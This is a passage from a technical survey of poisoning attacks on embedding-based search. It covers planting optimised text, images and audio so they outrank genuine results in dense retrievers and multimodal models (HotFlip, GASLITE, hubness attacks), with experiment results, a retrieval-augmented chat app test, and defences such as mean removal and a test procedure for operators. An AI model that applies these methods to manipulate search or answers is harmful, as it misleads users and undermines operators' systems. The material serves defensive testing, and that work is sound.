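The second penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, so rescaling them changes its value. This makes the solution unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. They expect similar problems in deep neural networks, where several penalties act on different layers, but their proof doesn't cover such networks.

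Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from training, not from cosine similarity. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, a rescaled solution generally violates that requirement. Normalising the vectors after training cannot recover the original directions, because training has already fixed one rescaling. Bouhsine accepts that the warning holds for recommender systems trained with the dot product, and for any model whose vectors are normalised only after training.

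Bouhsine's proof overlooks rescalings that lengthen a vector along one axis and shorten it along another so that its total length stays the same. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can both keep length 1 while their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. This is unlikely in a large and varied collection, so the main point still holds. That point is also close to the first remedy Steck and colleagues recommend, which is to train the model with the cosine.

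The safest choice is therefore a retriever trained on normalised vectors, as contrastive methods commonly are. Anyone who normalises a dot-product retriever's vectors to stop planted documents from gaining rank through vector length should measure search quality again afterwards.

### Whether crowded embeddings are easier to attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that cosine models with more crowded embeddings tended to be easier to attack. E5 is much more crowded than MiniLM, and one passage per topic reached 42.6% of unseen queries with E5 but 12.4% with MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif hypothesise that queries spread over a wider region need more documents to cover them. The pattern has at least one apparent exception. Arctic was more vulnerable than GTR-T5, even though its average cosine between queries and unrelated statements was lower (0.17 versus 0.40). This average is only a rough indicator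 of crowding, because it compares queries with documents.

In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma found that spread-out embeddings gave no protection against planted documents. They tried to fill a query's top ten places with ten of their own while a filter rejected documents that looked suspicious individually or as a group. They rebuilt the test for each of five models and counted the places taken by documents that passed the filter.

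| Model | Mean cosine between queries | Top ten places taken |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.061 | 8.3 |
| BGE-base | 0.364 | 8.7 |
| BGE-large | 0.416 | 8.8 |
| GTE-large | 0.719 | 7.6 |
| E5-large | 0.740 | 9.3 |

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Ben-Tov and Sharif asked how many queries one document can cover, which depends on how close the queries are to one another. Pathak and Sharma asked how many documents can be close to one query. A document that copies a query has a cosine near 1 with it in any embedding space, so that query's distance from other queries hardly matters. When Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a single known query, the attack always succeeded with both E5 and MiniLM, which fits this explanation.

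Pathak and Sharma go further and suggest that more spread-out embeddings favour the attacker. They base this on a second collection, drawn from the general web, where planted documents took 7.8 places, compared with 4.5 in the main collection. They argue that a broader collection has more outlying queries, for which the filter has few nearby sample queries to compare. The five models don't show this trend, as planted documents took the fewest places with one of the two models whose embeddings are most crowded.

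*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* compared seven retrievers, leaving out Contriever because of its long vectors. On MS MARCO, the mean cosine between documents correlated at 0.91 with the appearance rate of 50 planted documents. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rates fall into two groups, with four models below 1% and the other three between 6% and 10%. The paper reports no significant correlation of this kind for its other two collections.

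A low mean cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist broad attacks, and no evidence that it will protect a particular query. It may be more useful for judging how well a model handles ordinary search. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes checking a model's geometry to tell when its cosines are reliable, but this check does not show when they are safe from manipulation.

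### Removing the mean and whitening

An operator can also reduce crowding after the model has produced its vectors. Mean removal subtracts the collection's average vector from every query and document vector, then normalises the results. For example, if the average is (0.8, 0, 0), the query (0.8, 0.6, 0) becomes (0, 0.6, 0) after subtraction and (0, 1, 0) after normalisation.

| Document | Vector | Cosine before | Cosine after |
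|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant document | (0.8, 0.2, 0.57) | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Planted at the centre | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Planted for this query | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Before mean removal, the document at the centre ranks above the relevant one. Its cosine with the query is 0.80, and it would be the same for any other query equally far from the centre. After mean removal, the central document has no similarity to the query, but the document planted for this query is unaffected.

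The same approach gives a rough estimate for a real system. Suppose that queries and genuine documents have the same average vector, and that each of them has the same cosine to it. If $r$ is the mean cosine between random pairs, mean removal turns a cosine of $s$ into

$$\frac{s - r}{1 - r}$$

This preserves the order of the genuine documents, and only documents unusually close to the centre fall in the ranking. With BGE-large's mean cosine of 0.416, the entry score drops from 0.68 to 0.45. The mean cosine between unrelated queries becomes 0, so one document can cover only four of them instead of about a dozen. Covering 10,000 unrelated queries would take 2,500 documents instead of just over 800.

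Attacks on a single topic would lose much less. If the queries on a topic have a mean cosine of 0.6 with one another, removing the mean lowers this to 0.32. One document can then have an average cosine of at least √0.32, or 0.56, to any number of these queries, which is still above the new entry score of 0.45. Documents placed at the centres of clusters would probably keep much of their advantage for the same reason.

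Whitening subtracts the average, then rotates the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Suppose the rotated coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.88, mostly because both have a large first coordinate. Dividing by the standard deviations turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

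Whitening could weaken planted documents that exploit a few dominant directions, but it also magnifies directions in which the collection hardly varies, which may contain little besides noise. Like the rescaling in the matrix factorisation example, it can also change the order of genuine documents, so an operator would need to check search quality again.

Neither method can stop a document whose vector equals the query's. If the system transforms queries and documents in the same way, equal vectors stay equal and their cosine is still 1. An attacker who knows about the change can also optimise for the transformed vectors. An attacker without access to the collection could probably estimate its average from similar public texts, though less precisely.

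No test of mean removal or whitening against planted documents appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* measured ordinary accuracy and found that mean removal followed by normalisation changed the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification by less than 0.005 across three language models. This fits the estimate that genuine rankings would barely change, but the experiment involved neither document search nor an attacker.

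*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reduced crowding by penalising the cosine between documents while training a small Qwen3 model. On a financial collection, this lowered the mean cosine from 0.801 to 0.139 without affecting search quality. The new model was no more stable when users misspelled or rephrased their queries. The paper did not test it with planted documents, so the effect on poisoning remains unknown.

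### What to look for in a model

A model with better search quality isn't always more resistant to attack. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's table, aMPNet's search quality is about two points below that of E5 and Arctic, but ten planted passages per topic reached only 26.5% of queries with aMPNet, compared with 70% or more with the other two. An operator whose collection is open to outsiders may accept that loss in quality. MiniLM has lower search quality and higher appearance rates than aMPNet.

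Within a model family, larger retrievers may be harder to manipulate. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, 50 planted documents reached 25.1% of HotpotQA queries with the smallest Qwen3 retriever (0.6 billion parameters) and 11.0% with the largest (8 billion). On Natural Questions, however, the middle-sized model did slightly better than the largest. Training for searches that require reasoning gave no consistent advantage.

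The retriever GTE did best in that study, and the planted documents never reached its results in any of three collections. Its developers have not published enough about its training to explain why. The researchers tried reducing crowding in a small Qwen3 model and letting it read text in both directions, as GTE does, but neither change made it consistently more stable.

A model with a rate of 0% in one test can still be vulnerable to other attacks. The study used an improved version of the 2023 attack and aimed at queries of every kind, the hardest target. Ben-Tov and Sharif used an attack considerably stronger than the original 2023 version to test GTE-ModernBERT, a smaller model from the same family. That model was about as vulnerable to attacks on a single topic as the average of their nine main models, and one planted passage was enough to enter the top ten for every known query.

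## Testing a text search with planted documents

A published attack rate applies to one model, one collection and one method of attack. Operators can measure their own exposure by planting documents in a copy of their index and counting the test queries that return them. The planted text should be harmless and easy to recognise, such as praise for a product that doesn't exist, and should never enter the index that users search.

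### Raising the effort step by step

Ben-Tov and Sharif planted the same message alone, then with added wording from the target queries, and then with added text that they had optimised against the retriever. Because the message stayed the same, any difference in ranking came from the added text. An operator can work in the same order, from the simplest test to the most demanding, keeping the queries, k and the number of documents the same each time.

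Planting the message alone serves as a control. If it enters the top-k, an attacker doesn't need to manipulate the ranking. Either the message is already close to the queries or the collection contains little else relevant to them. The operator would then gain more from restricting who can add documents, or from adding better ones, than from changing the similarity score.

Copying a query's wording into a document takes no technical skill and no access to the embedding model. It is the simplest form of keyword stuffing, the old trick of filling a page with search terms. If it works, anyone who can add a document and guess the query can manipulate the ranking, and keeping the model secret won't prevent it.

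A tester can plant documents containing optimised text to estimate what a skilled attacker could achieve. Optimising the text requires the model's weights, or at least the vectors it returns. Comparing the results with those for documents that use the query's wording shows how much an attacker gains from access to the model.

### Keeping test queries apart

If the attack targets one known query, the tester can build the document for that query and test it on the same one. If it targets a topic, the tester needs separate queries for building the document and measuring its success, because real attackers don't know exactly what users will type.

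The centroid calculations showed that an optimised document fits the queries used to optimise it better than it fits new ones. Testing it on those same queries would therefore overstate the danger, especially if the queries are few and unrelated.

Ben-Tov and Sharif used half of each topic's queries to build the passages and the other half to test them. The halves still overlapped because many people type nearly the same query, such as a question about the price of an iPhone. To measure the effect, they looked separately at the 30% of test queries least similar to any query used for building. The appearance rate fell from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages. Near-identical queries had raised the rates, but most of the success didn't depend on them. Testers can avoid the problem by grouping near-identical queries before the split and keeping each group in one half.

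A single run can also mislead, because the optimisation starts from a random text. Li and colleagues tested their faster version of the 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues. One passage planted against Contriever-MS reached 45% of Natural Questions queries on average, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points over five runs. With 50 passages, the average rose to 95% and the standard deviation fell to 2.4 points. The original code was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points for a single passage, because it combines the gradients of many queries. A tester who uses the faster version with few planted documents therefore needs several runs.

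### How HotFlip chooses words

The ideal vector for a planted document is easy to calculate, but finding a text that produces it is hard because text can only be changed in whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about three million ways to change a single token in a 100-token passage, and finding the exact effect of each requires embedding the new text.

HotFlip, which Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 as an attack on text classifiers, estimates the effect of each swap first. Zhong and colleagues adapted it to retrieval and added an exact check. Inside the model, every token begins as a vector of its own. Let $e$ be the vector of the token that may be replaced, and let $f(e)$ be the document's similarity to its target when the rest of the text stays the same. The gradient $g$ gives the rate at which $f$ changes as each number in $e$ changes. For a replacement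 token with the vector $e'$,

$$f(e') \approx f(e) + g \cdot (e' - e)$$

This linear estimate treats the similarity as changing at a constant rate from $e$ to $e'$. One gradient calculation is enough to compare the whole vocabulary, because only $g \cdot e'$ differs between candidates.

Suppose the similarity is 0.50, the current token has the vector (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.02, 0.04). For a candidate with the vector (0, 3), the estimated gain is 0.02 × (−1) + 0.04 × 3 = 0.10. For a candidate with the vector (2, 1), it is 0.02 × 1 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.06. The estimated gain is larger for (0, 3), but the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and (0, 3) is more than twice as far from the current vector as (2, 1).

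The attack therefore embeds the text again with each of the most promising candidates. If the exact similarities are 0.47 for (0, 3) and 0.55 for (2, 1), it picks (2, 1). If no candidate improves on 0.50, it keeps the current token. It then repeats the procedure at other positions.

Checking a swap before making it appears to matter a great deal. *TROPT* compares 14 methods of optimising text, including the original HotFlip, which makes the swap with the best estimated effect without checking it. In tests on language models, HotFlip did significantly worse than every other method. The methods ranked much the same on four embedding models, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

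Such a test has become faster to run. The 2023 attack calculated gradients for many individual queries. Li and colleagues instead used a single gradient for the queries' average vector, which cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. A test with 50 passages now takes about half a day instead of more than eight days.

A search of this kind can still get stuck on a text that no single swap improves, even though a very different text would score higher. A low appearance rate can therefore mean either that the retriever is resistant or that the search was too weak.

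### One known query

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the nine retrievers compared earlier, using the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Their own attack, GASLITE, is based on HotFlip but estimates the effect of swaps more accurately. In the simplest test, they planted one passage for each of about 50 queries. Each passage opened with a toxic statement unrelated to the query.

The statement alone never entered the top ten. With GASLITE's text added, the passage ranked first for every query on all nine retrievers. The table shows the results for the two weaker methods.

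| Retriever | Query wording added: top ten | Query wording added: first place | 2023 attack: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96% | 59% | 49% |
| Arctic | 90% | 84% | 100% |
| E5 | 59% | 27% | 35% |
| Contriever-MS | 59% | 14% | 73% |
| GTR-T5 | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| mMPNet | 45% | 12% | 98% |
| MiniLM | 33% | 10% | 100% |
| aMPNet | 33% | 6% | 100% |
| ANCE | 31% | 6% | 100% |

Adding the query once to an otherwise irrelevant passage put the passage in the top ten for between 31% and 96% of queries. Repeating the query to fill the available space worked less well.

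GASLITE's optimised text raised similarity scores more than adding the query did. With MiniLM, the average cosine between passage and query was 0.02 for the statement alone, 0.62 with the query added and 0.97 with GASLITE's text. For the question about Hopalong Cassidy's horse, the passage that names the horse had a cosine of 0.91 under E5. The planted passage had 0.98, even though it opens with an insult to disabled people and continues with near-gibberish.

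On Contriever, E5 and GTR-T5, the 2023 attack did worse than just adding the query, mainly because it optimises a list of tokens, while a real system receives text. When the system splits that text into tokens again, it may get different ones, and the gain in similarity disappears. Testers should therefore measure the finished text after the system itself has processed it.

A tester relying on the 2023 attack would have counted E5 and GTR-T5 among the most resistant of the nine retrievers, although GASLITE's planted documents ranked first on both every time. Targeting a single known query is therefore a useful check on the test. GASLITE reached the top ten for every such query on these nine retrievers and on three newer ones. If an optimisation method can't do this on the operator's system, a low success rate on harder targets is weak evidence that the retriever is resistant.

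### One topic

To test attacks on a topic, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, including Harry Potter, vaccines, mortgages and Boston, with between 116 and 494 queries each. The planted message was a negative opinion about the subject. Although this was on topic, a single passage containing only the message did not appear in the top results for any unseen query on seven of the nine retrievers.

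Adding sample queries to a passage had worked for a single query but mostly failed for a topic. One passage filled with sample queries reached 16% of unseen queries on Contriever and none on the other eight retrievers. The best target is the average of the queries' vectors, but a model embeds a list of queries as one text, whose vector need not be close to that average.

Optimised text succeeded, unlike the list of queries. In the earlier comparison, ten GASLITE passages per topic, about one for every million genuine passages, reached more than half of unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers. The rates also varied between topics. On MiniLM, they averaged 38% with a standard deviation of 15 points, so operators should test several topics before drawing conclusions about a model.

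Many planted passages narrowly missed the top ten. On every retriever, ten passages per topic reached the top 100 for nearly all unseen queries. A system that passes 100 candidates to a re-ranker would therefore pass it planted text on almost every query about the topic.

The researchers also simulated a perfect attack by using vectors instead of text. They divided the sample queries into clusters, placed a vector at each cluster's centroid and counted the unseen queries for which these vectors entered the top ten. With ten passages per topic, GASLITE's text achieved most of the simulated attack's success on every retriever.

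An operator can use the same simulation as a first test. It needs only the index and a sample of queries, takes little computing time and produces no attack text that could leak. A real attack can do better than the simulation estimates, because the centroid is not always the best target. With the dot product, the tester must also choose a length for the planted vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a length that 99% of genuine passage vectors stay below, and on Contriever-MS the actual attack text did better than the simulation because its vectors were longer.

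### Queries of every kind

Attacks that targeted all kinds of queries at once were much harder. Ben-Tov and Sharif built passages from 25,000 varied queries and tested them on about 7,000 others. Neither the message alone nor the message with sample queries reached the top 100. With 100 passages, the 2023 attack's success rate stayed below 6% on every retriever. Zhong and colleagues had reported far higher rates for Contriever, but their passages carried no message, and they gave the model tokens directly instead of text.

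GASLITE did better, but only with many passages. With 100 passages, only four of the nine models fell within the 5% to 20% range that Ben-Tov and Sharif give for most models. The two Contriever models were far above that range and three others were below 4%, so an operator can't use it to infer the risk for one model.

A low rate on general queries also doesn't guarantee a low rate on a specialised collection. The researchers tried the same passages on other sets of queries and found that they did notably better on narrow sets, such as scientific claims and financial questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that passages built from very diverse queries easily cover a narrower range.

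Some retrievers are vulnerable even to an attacker who has no sample queries. Li and colleagues aimed planted passages at the centres of clusters of documents rather than clusters of queries. They tested this on a collection of 8,674 arguments and another of 57,638 financial texts. With Contriever and Contriever-MS, planting about one passage in the smaller collection and six in the larger (0.01% of each) was enough to get a planted passage into the top 20 for more than 80% of queries. The attack had little effect on two versions of DPR or on Dragon+, a more recent retriever.

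### A chat application and an invented phone

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested whether their passages would work in a complete application. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books into Open WebUI, a popular program for chatting with a language model about one's own documents. By default, the program used MiniLM to find three passages for each question.

The researchers reused the ten passages they had already made from MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter, inserting them at random places in the first book. The program then split the book into chunks, which often contained both planted and genuine text. The 20 questions were about how the books portray Harry.

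| Version of the books | Message retrieved | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Message alone inserted | 5% | 0% |
| Optimised passages inserted | 65% | 35% |

The attack still worked with a different collection, new questions and the program's own chunking. The researchers had built the passages for MiniLM, the model used in the test, so the attack did not have to work on a different model. An attacker could often target the right model too, since many people leave default settings unchanged.

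With only 20 questions, the percentages are imprecise. The 65% rate represents 13 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. For the seven negative answers (35%), the interval is about 18% to 57%. The questions also favoured the attack, because several asked for an opinion, such as whether Harry Potter is egotistic, and the planted text called him self-absorbed. The attack might have changed fewer answers to factual questions about the plot.

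Some of the negative answers were also milder than the label suggests. When asked whether Harry Potter is egotistic, the chatbot reported the planted description as a view found in its sources, then added that readers' opinions vary. The language model that graded the answers labelled this one negative. An operator running a similar test could count answers that endorse a planted claim separately from those that only report it.

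In their other study, the researchers invented a phone brand and tried to promote it to people shopping for a phone. They generated 150 shopping questions and added 200 passages promoting real brands to the MS MARCO collection, some written as direct answers to such questions. The retriever was E5. They used half of the questions to optimise ten advertisements for the invented phone and kept the rest for testing.

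Ten plain copies of the advertisement never entered the top ten, but the optimised versions did for 76.2% of the test questions. Apple's phones, which the researchers identified by terms that occur in about 115,000 passages, appeared for 77.5% of questions before the attack and 75.0% after it. Google's Pixel fell from 68.8% to 65.0%, and Samsung's Galaxy stayed at 82.5%. Ten optimised passages therefore made an unknown brand about as visible as Apple's.

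The study counted a brand as visible if any of its terms appeared among the ten results, so it did not measure which brand ranked higher. It also did not test whether shoppers would believe what they read. The advertisement was a parody that presented deleting its owner's photos as a selling point, and the optimised text after it made little sense to a human reader.

### Newer and proprietary models

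Many newer retrievers are built on large language models, and these have generally resisted HotFlip better than older retrievers. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* tested six of them in 2026, along with Contriever and BGE-M3, which use an older type of model. The table shows how often at least one of 50 planted documents entered the top 20 for unseen queries.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
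|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results depend heavily on the collection. Linq looks almost immune on MS MARCO, but planted documents reached 44% of HotpotQA queries. The results also depend on how many documents the attacker can plant. With ten planted documents instead of 50, the share of HotpotQA queries reached with Linq was 15.6%.

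Li and colleagues found a similar trend among older designs. Fifty optimised passages reached nearly all Natural Questions queries on Contriever, but only 23.9% on TAS-B and 19.2% on Dragon+, the most advanced retriever in their comparison. They suspect vector length partly explains the difference, because on Dragon+ the vectors of optimised passages were only slightly longer than those of genuine ones.

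Both of these studies targeted queries of every kind, so their low rates are weak evidence about narrower attacks. Ben-Tov and Sharif had more success with GASLITE on GTE-ModernBERT and other newer retrievers. The smallest Qwen3 model was about as vulnerable to attacks on a topic as the nine main retrievers, whose average rate was 64% with ten passages. Stella, another retriever based on a language model, was slightly more resistant, though the researchers suspect that an attack tuned for larger models would do better.

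The smallest Qwen3 model was more vulnerable to GASLITE passages aimed at one topic than to HotFlip documents aimed at all queries. In the HotFlip test, 50 documents reached the top 20 for 25.1% of HotpotQA queries. In the GASLITE test, ten passages reached the top ten for most of the topic's queries, even though each passage also had to carry a message. The two tests used different collections, so they can't separate the effect of GASLITE from that of the narrower target.

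In one single-topic test, a proprietary model proved no safer than an open one. *TROPT* used Harry Potter queries to compare E5, whose weights are public, with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which is available only through the company's interface. Without gradients, the attack on OpenAI's model used random search, making random changes to the text and keeping those that brought the returned vector closer to the target. *TROPT* reports that ten passages entered the top ten for 72% to 76% of 62 unseen queries on the two models, a difference of about two queries.

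Gradients make an attack more efficient, but it can work without them. In the comparison of optimisation methods on language models, one method replaced the gradient with random numbers and relied entirely on the exact check. It performed about as well as GCG, a widely used gradient-based method.

### Why optimised text rarely transfers

An attacker who can't query the target model might optimise a text against a public model and hope it also works on the target. Li and colleagues tested this with seven retrievers. They made passages to attack each one, then added them to a collection searched by the others. Most of the success rates were 0.0%. The highest was 8.9%, for passages made against Contriever-MS and tested on Contriever, the model Contriever-MS was trained from. The rate was only 0.5% in the opposite direction. The 2026 study of newer retrievers found success rates below 1% for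 every pair.

Li and colleagues suspect that the attack depends too closely on the gradients of one model. Each swap exploits how that model represents particular tokens, which another model represents differently. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* adds differences in architecture and training as possible causes, which would explain why transfer was even weaker among its more varied models. Neither study isolated the cause.

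Good retrievers do agree on ordinary text, however, because they have all learned to match questions with similarly worded passages. Adding the query to the message worked to some degree on all nine of Ben-Tov and Sharif's retrievers, and it required no access to the models. Switching to a different embedding model would therefore probably make existing optimised passages useless, at least until the attacker gained access to the new model, but passages that copy a query's wording could continue to rank unchanged.

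## Testing image and audio search

Many search systems find pictures or recordings from a written description. Multimodal models such as CLIP embed text and images in the same space, so a system can compare a caption directly with a photograph. ImageBind does the same for sound and several other kinds of input. Search systems that use these models also rank by cosine similarity, so an attacker can plant images and recordings, as well as text, in them.

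### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

HotFlip's estimates can be unreliable because a new token's vector may be far from the old one. Pixels can be changed in small steps, which keeps the estimates accurate. An attacker with the model's weights can make each pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever raises the similarity, then recalculate the gradient and repeat. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* that gradients reach the pixels directly, but in a text model they stop where the model looks up each token's vector.

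Small changes to an image can also add up to a large change in cosine. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If adjusting each one raises the cosine by 0.000002, adjusting them all raises it by about 0.3. A passage of 100 tokens has only 100 places to change, and a reader can see every change.

Zhang and colleagues used this to turn ordinary images and recordings into hubs. For an original item $x$ and the centroid $c$ of a sample of queries, their attack looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

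$$\max_{\delta}\; \cos\big(E(x+\delta),\, c\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

$E$ is the embedding model, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single pixel or sound value may change. The attack moves the item's vector as close as it can to the average direction of the queries, while people still see or hear nearly the same thing. The item can be anything, such as an advertisement unrelated to the queries.

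### One image for thousands of captions

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on MS COCO, a collection of 5,000 photographs with five captions each. The planted image discussed earlier came from this test, with ImageBind as the model. It ranked first more than 21,000 times, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. They used only 100 of the 25,000 captions to alter it.

The table shows averages over 100 altered images per model. The two OpenCLIP models are versions of CLIP with different architectures, and AudioCLIP extends CLIP to sound.

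| Model | Correct image first, before | Correct image first, after | Altered image first | Altered image in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 87.5% |

AudioCLIP resisted manipulation best but was also the worst at finding the correct image. Its results varied between altered images with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so a tester should try several starting images.

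One altered image takes one place in the results, so the correct image usually stays near the top. With ImageBind, the share of captions with the correct image in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. Someone browsing the results would still find the correct image, but a system that passes only the first result to a language model would miss it.

Halving the permitted change reduced ImageBind's first-place rate from 85.1% to 62.8%, while quadrupling it raised the rate only to 91.5%. Using more than 100 captions hardly helped either. The choice of target mattered more, since the altered image came first for only 11.8% of captions when the researchers aimed at the most central real caption instead of the centroid.

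In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) repeated the optimisation with CLIP embeddings of MS COCO and of food photographs. Their planted vectors also appeared in far more result lists than genuine images did. But they adjusted the vectors directly, so their experiment doesn't show that an altered image can produce such a vector.

### Sound recordings and search by image

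For audio, Zhang and colleagues searched 816 recordings using their captions. One altered recording came first for 52.2% of captions with ImageBind and 58.0% with AudioCLIP, and it reached the top ten for 81.3% and 85.8% respectively. Search was poor even before the attack, when ImageBind ranked the correct recording first for only 10.6% of captions.

Image-to-image search was harder to manipulate. The collection held 200 bird photographs, one per species, and the queries were 5,724 other photographs of those species.

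| Model | Altered image first | Altered image in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 4.1% | 90.7% |
| ImageBind | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 20.0% | 77.7% |

The altered image rarely came first but usually reached the top ten. The collection had only 200 images, so the top ten made up 5% of it. The altered image might reach the top ten less often in a larger collection, which would probably contain more close matches for each query.

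### The gap between images and text

Average cosines under ImageBind help to explain why captions are so much easier to exploit than image queries.

| Compared vectors | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Two captions | 0.219 |
| Two images | 0.292 |
| An image and a random caption | 0.014 |
| An image and its correct caption | 0.311 |
| The captions' centroid and a caption | 0.454 |
| The altered image and a caption | 0.392 |

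The centroid formula predicts an average cosine of √0.219, or 0.47, between a vector at the centre of many captions and the captions themselves, close to the measured 0.454. Captions have an average cosine of only 0.311 with their correct images, so a typical caption is closer to the centre than to its own image.

The altered image doesn't quite reach the centre. Its cosine to the centroid is 0.392/0.454, or 0.86, about the same as Pathak and Sharma achieved with optimised text. But its 0.392 is still well above the 0.311 of a correct image in ImageBind, whereas even a perfectly central document fell just short of the entry score for the BGE-large text queries.

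Without building an attack, an operator can compare the square root of the mean cosine between sample queries with the average cosine between those queries and their correct results. If the first number is clearly higher, one item could outrank the correct results for many queries.

Correct images score so low because the model places images and text in separate regions, a separation researchers call the modality gap. The average cosine between images and random captions, 0.014, is also the dot product of the two groups' centroids. The centroids' lengths are about √0.219 = 0.47 and √0.292 = 0.54, so the cosine between them is 0.014/(0.47 × 0.54), or 0.06, which means they are almost at right angles.

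Few ordinary images lie far across this gap. *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) measured their positions along the line between the image and caption centres and found a standard deviation of 11.7% of the distance between the centres for ImageBind and 5.3% for a version of CLIP. An altered image that moves most of the way towards the captions therefore competes with few ordinary images there.

The gap results from how these models learn. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, point out that the usual training objective is almost fully satisfied once each image is closer to its own caption than to any other, even if the two vectors don't coincide. Images and text start out in separate, tight clusters, and the researchers prove that under certain conditions training aligns the clusters in every direction except the one that separates them.

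When the query is an image, genuine images share its region and can score much higher, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is why altered images seldom came first in the bird test. A test in the opposite direction by Chang and colleagues supports this explanation. They used images to search MS COCO captions and planted text aimed at a set of target images. Two optimised tokens put the text in the top five for 40% of queries, and five tokens put it first every time. The gap can therefore also help an attacker who plants text, although this attack targeted only chosen queries.

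Chowers and colleagues also propose narrowing the gap by shifting all vectors of one kind towards the average of the other. For many models, this made results more stable under random noise, rephrased text and compressed vectors, without reducing accuracy. They don't report a test with planted images. The shift should weaken hubs aimed at all captions, because the queries would then be centred where the genuine images are, but it would probably do little against an image made for one query.

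### Searching pictures of document pages

Some newer systems store a picture of each document page instead of extracting its text. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on a collection of 1,000 pages. With CLIP-L, a large version of CLIP, one altered page came first for 90% to 98% of held-out queries. With ColPali and GME, two models trained for page search, it never came first, though it reached the top five for about 5% of queries with ColPali and 13% to 19% with GME. In a second collection, the altered page came first for over 70% of queries with CLIP-L and at most 5% with the others.

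The researchers link the difference to the modality gap. In their plots, CLIP-L's queries and pages form separate groups, while those of ColPali and GME mix. But the models also differ in other ways. Before the attack, CLIP-L ranked the correct page first for only 21% of queries, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME, so the altered page had weaker competition. ColPali also stores many vectors per page and matches each part of the query with the closest one. When the researchers averaged the similarities instead of using only the closest match, the altered page ranked first for 25% of queries, up from 0%. There were also few held-out queries, about 20 in the first collection and ten in the second.

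Zhuang and colleagues had more success against ColPali. One altered page reached the top ten for 26.4% of unseen queries. Against DSE, which stores one vector per page, the figure was 41.9%. They tried to manipulate only the ranking, and their changes could leave visible marks, while Shereen and colleagues kept the changes almost invisible and also tried to control the answer. ColPali's resistance therefore depends partly on how much the attacker is willing to alter the page.

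A single known query was again much easier to target. In the first collection, the altered page ranked first in 40% to 60% of attempts with ColPali and 60% to 80% with GME. In the second, it ranked first in every attempt. Each figure comes from only five attempts.

An attacker may not need gradients. Shereen and colleagues asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to generate an image for a given question and answer. The images ranked first in every attempt with CLIP-L and GME and in three of five with ColPali. The researchers attribute this to the text Gemini drew in the images, which the retrieval models can read. Adding that text is the visual equivalent of copying a query's wording into a document.

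### Hubs for one topic

Zhang and colleagues defined the topic each hub targeted either as every caption containing a chosen word or as one of 1,000 clusters of similar captions, which need not share any words.

| Target | Targeted captions: first | Targeted captions: top ten | All captions: first | All captions: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions sharing a word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
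| Cluster of similar captions | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their vectors are more spread out than those in a cluster. This is why hubs aimed at clusters were more effective.

The cluster hubs were not very selective, however. Such a hub came first for 8.6% of all captions, or about 2,150, while an average cluster has 25, so most of those captions were unrelated to the hub's topic. The modality gap may be one reason, since moving an image towards any group of captions also moves it towards captions in general. Habler and colleagues made their topic hubs more selective by penalising similarity to other topics. On a scale from 0, where all of a hub's queries fall in one cluster, to 1, where they are spread evenly over clusters, their topic hubs scored 0.06 and universal hubs 0.92.

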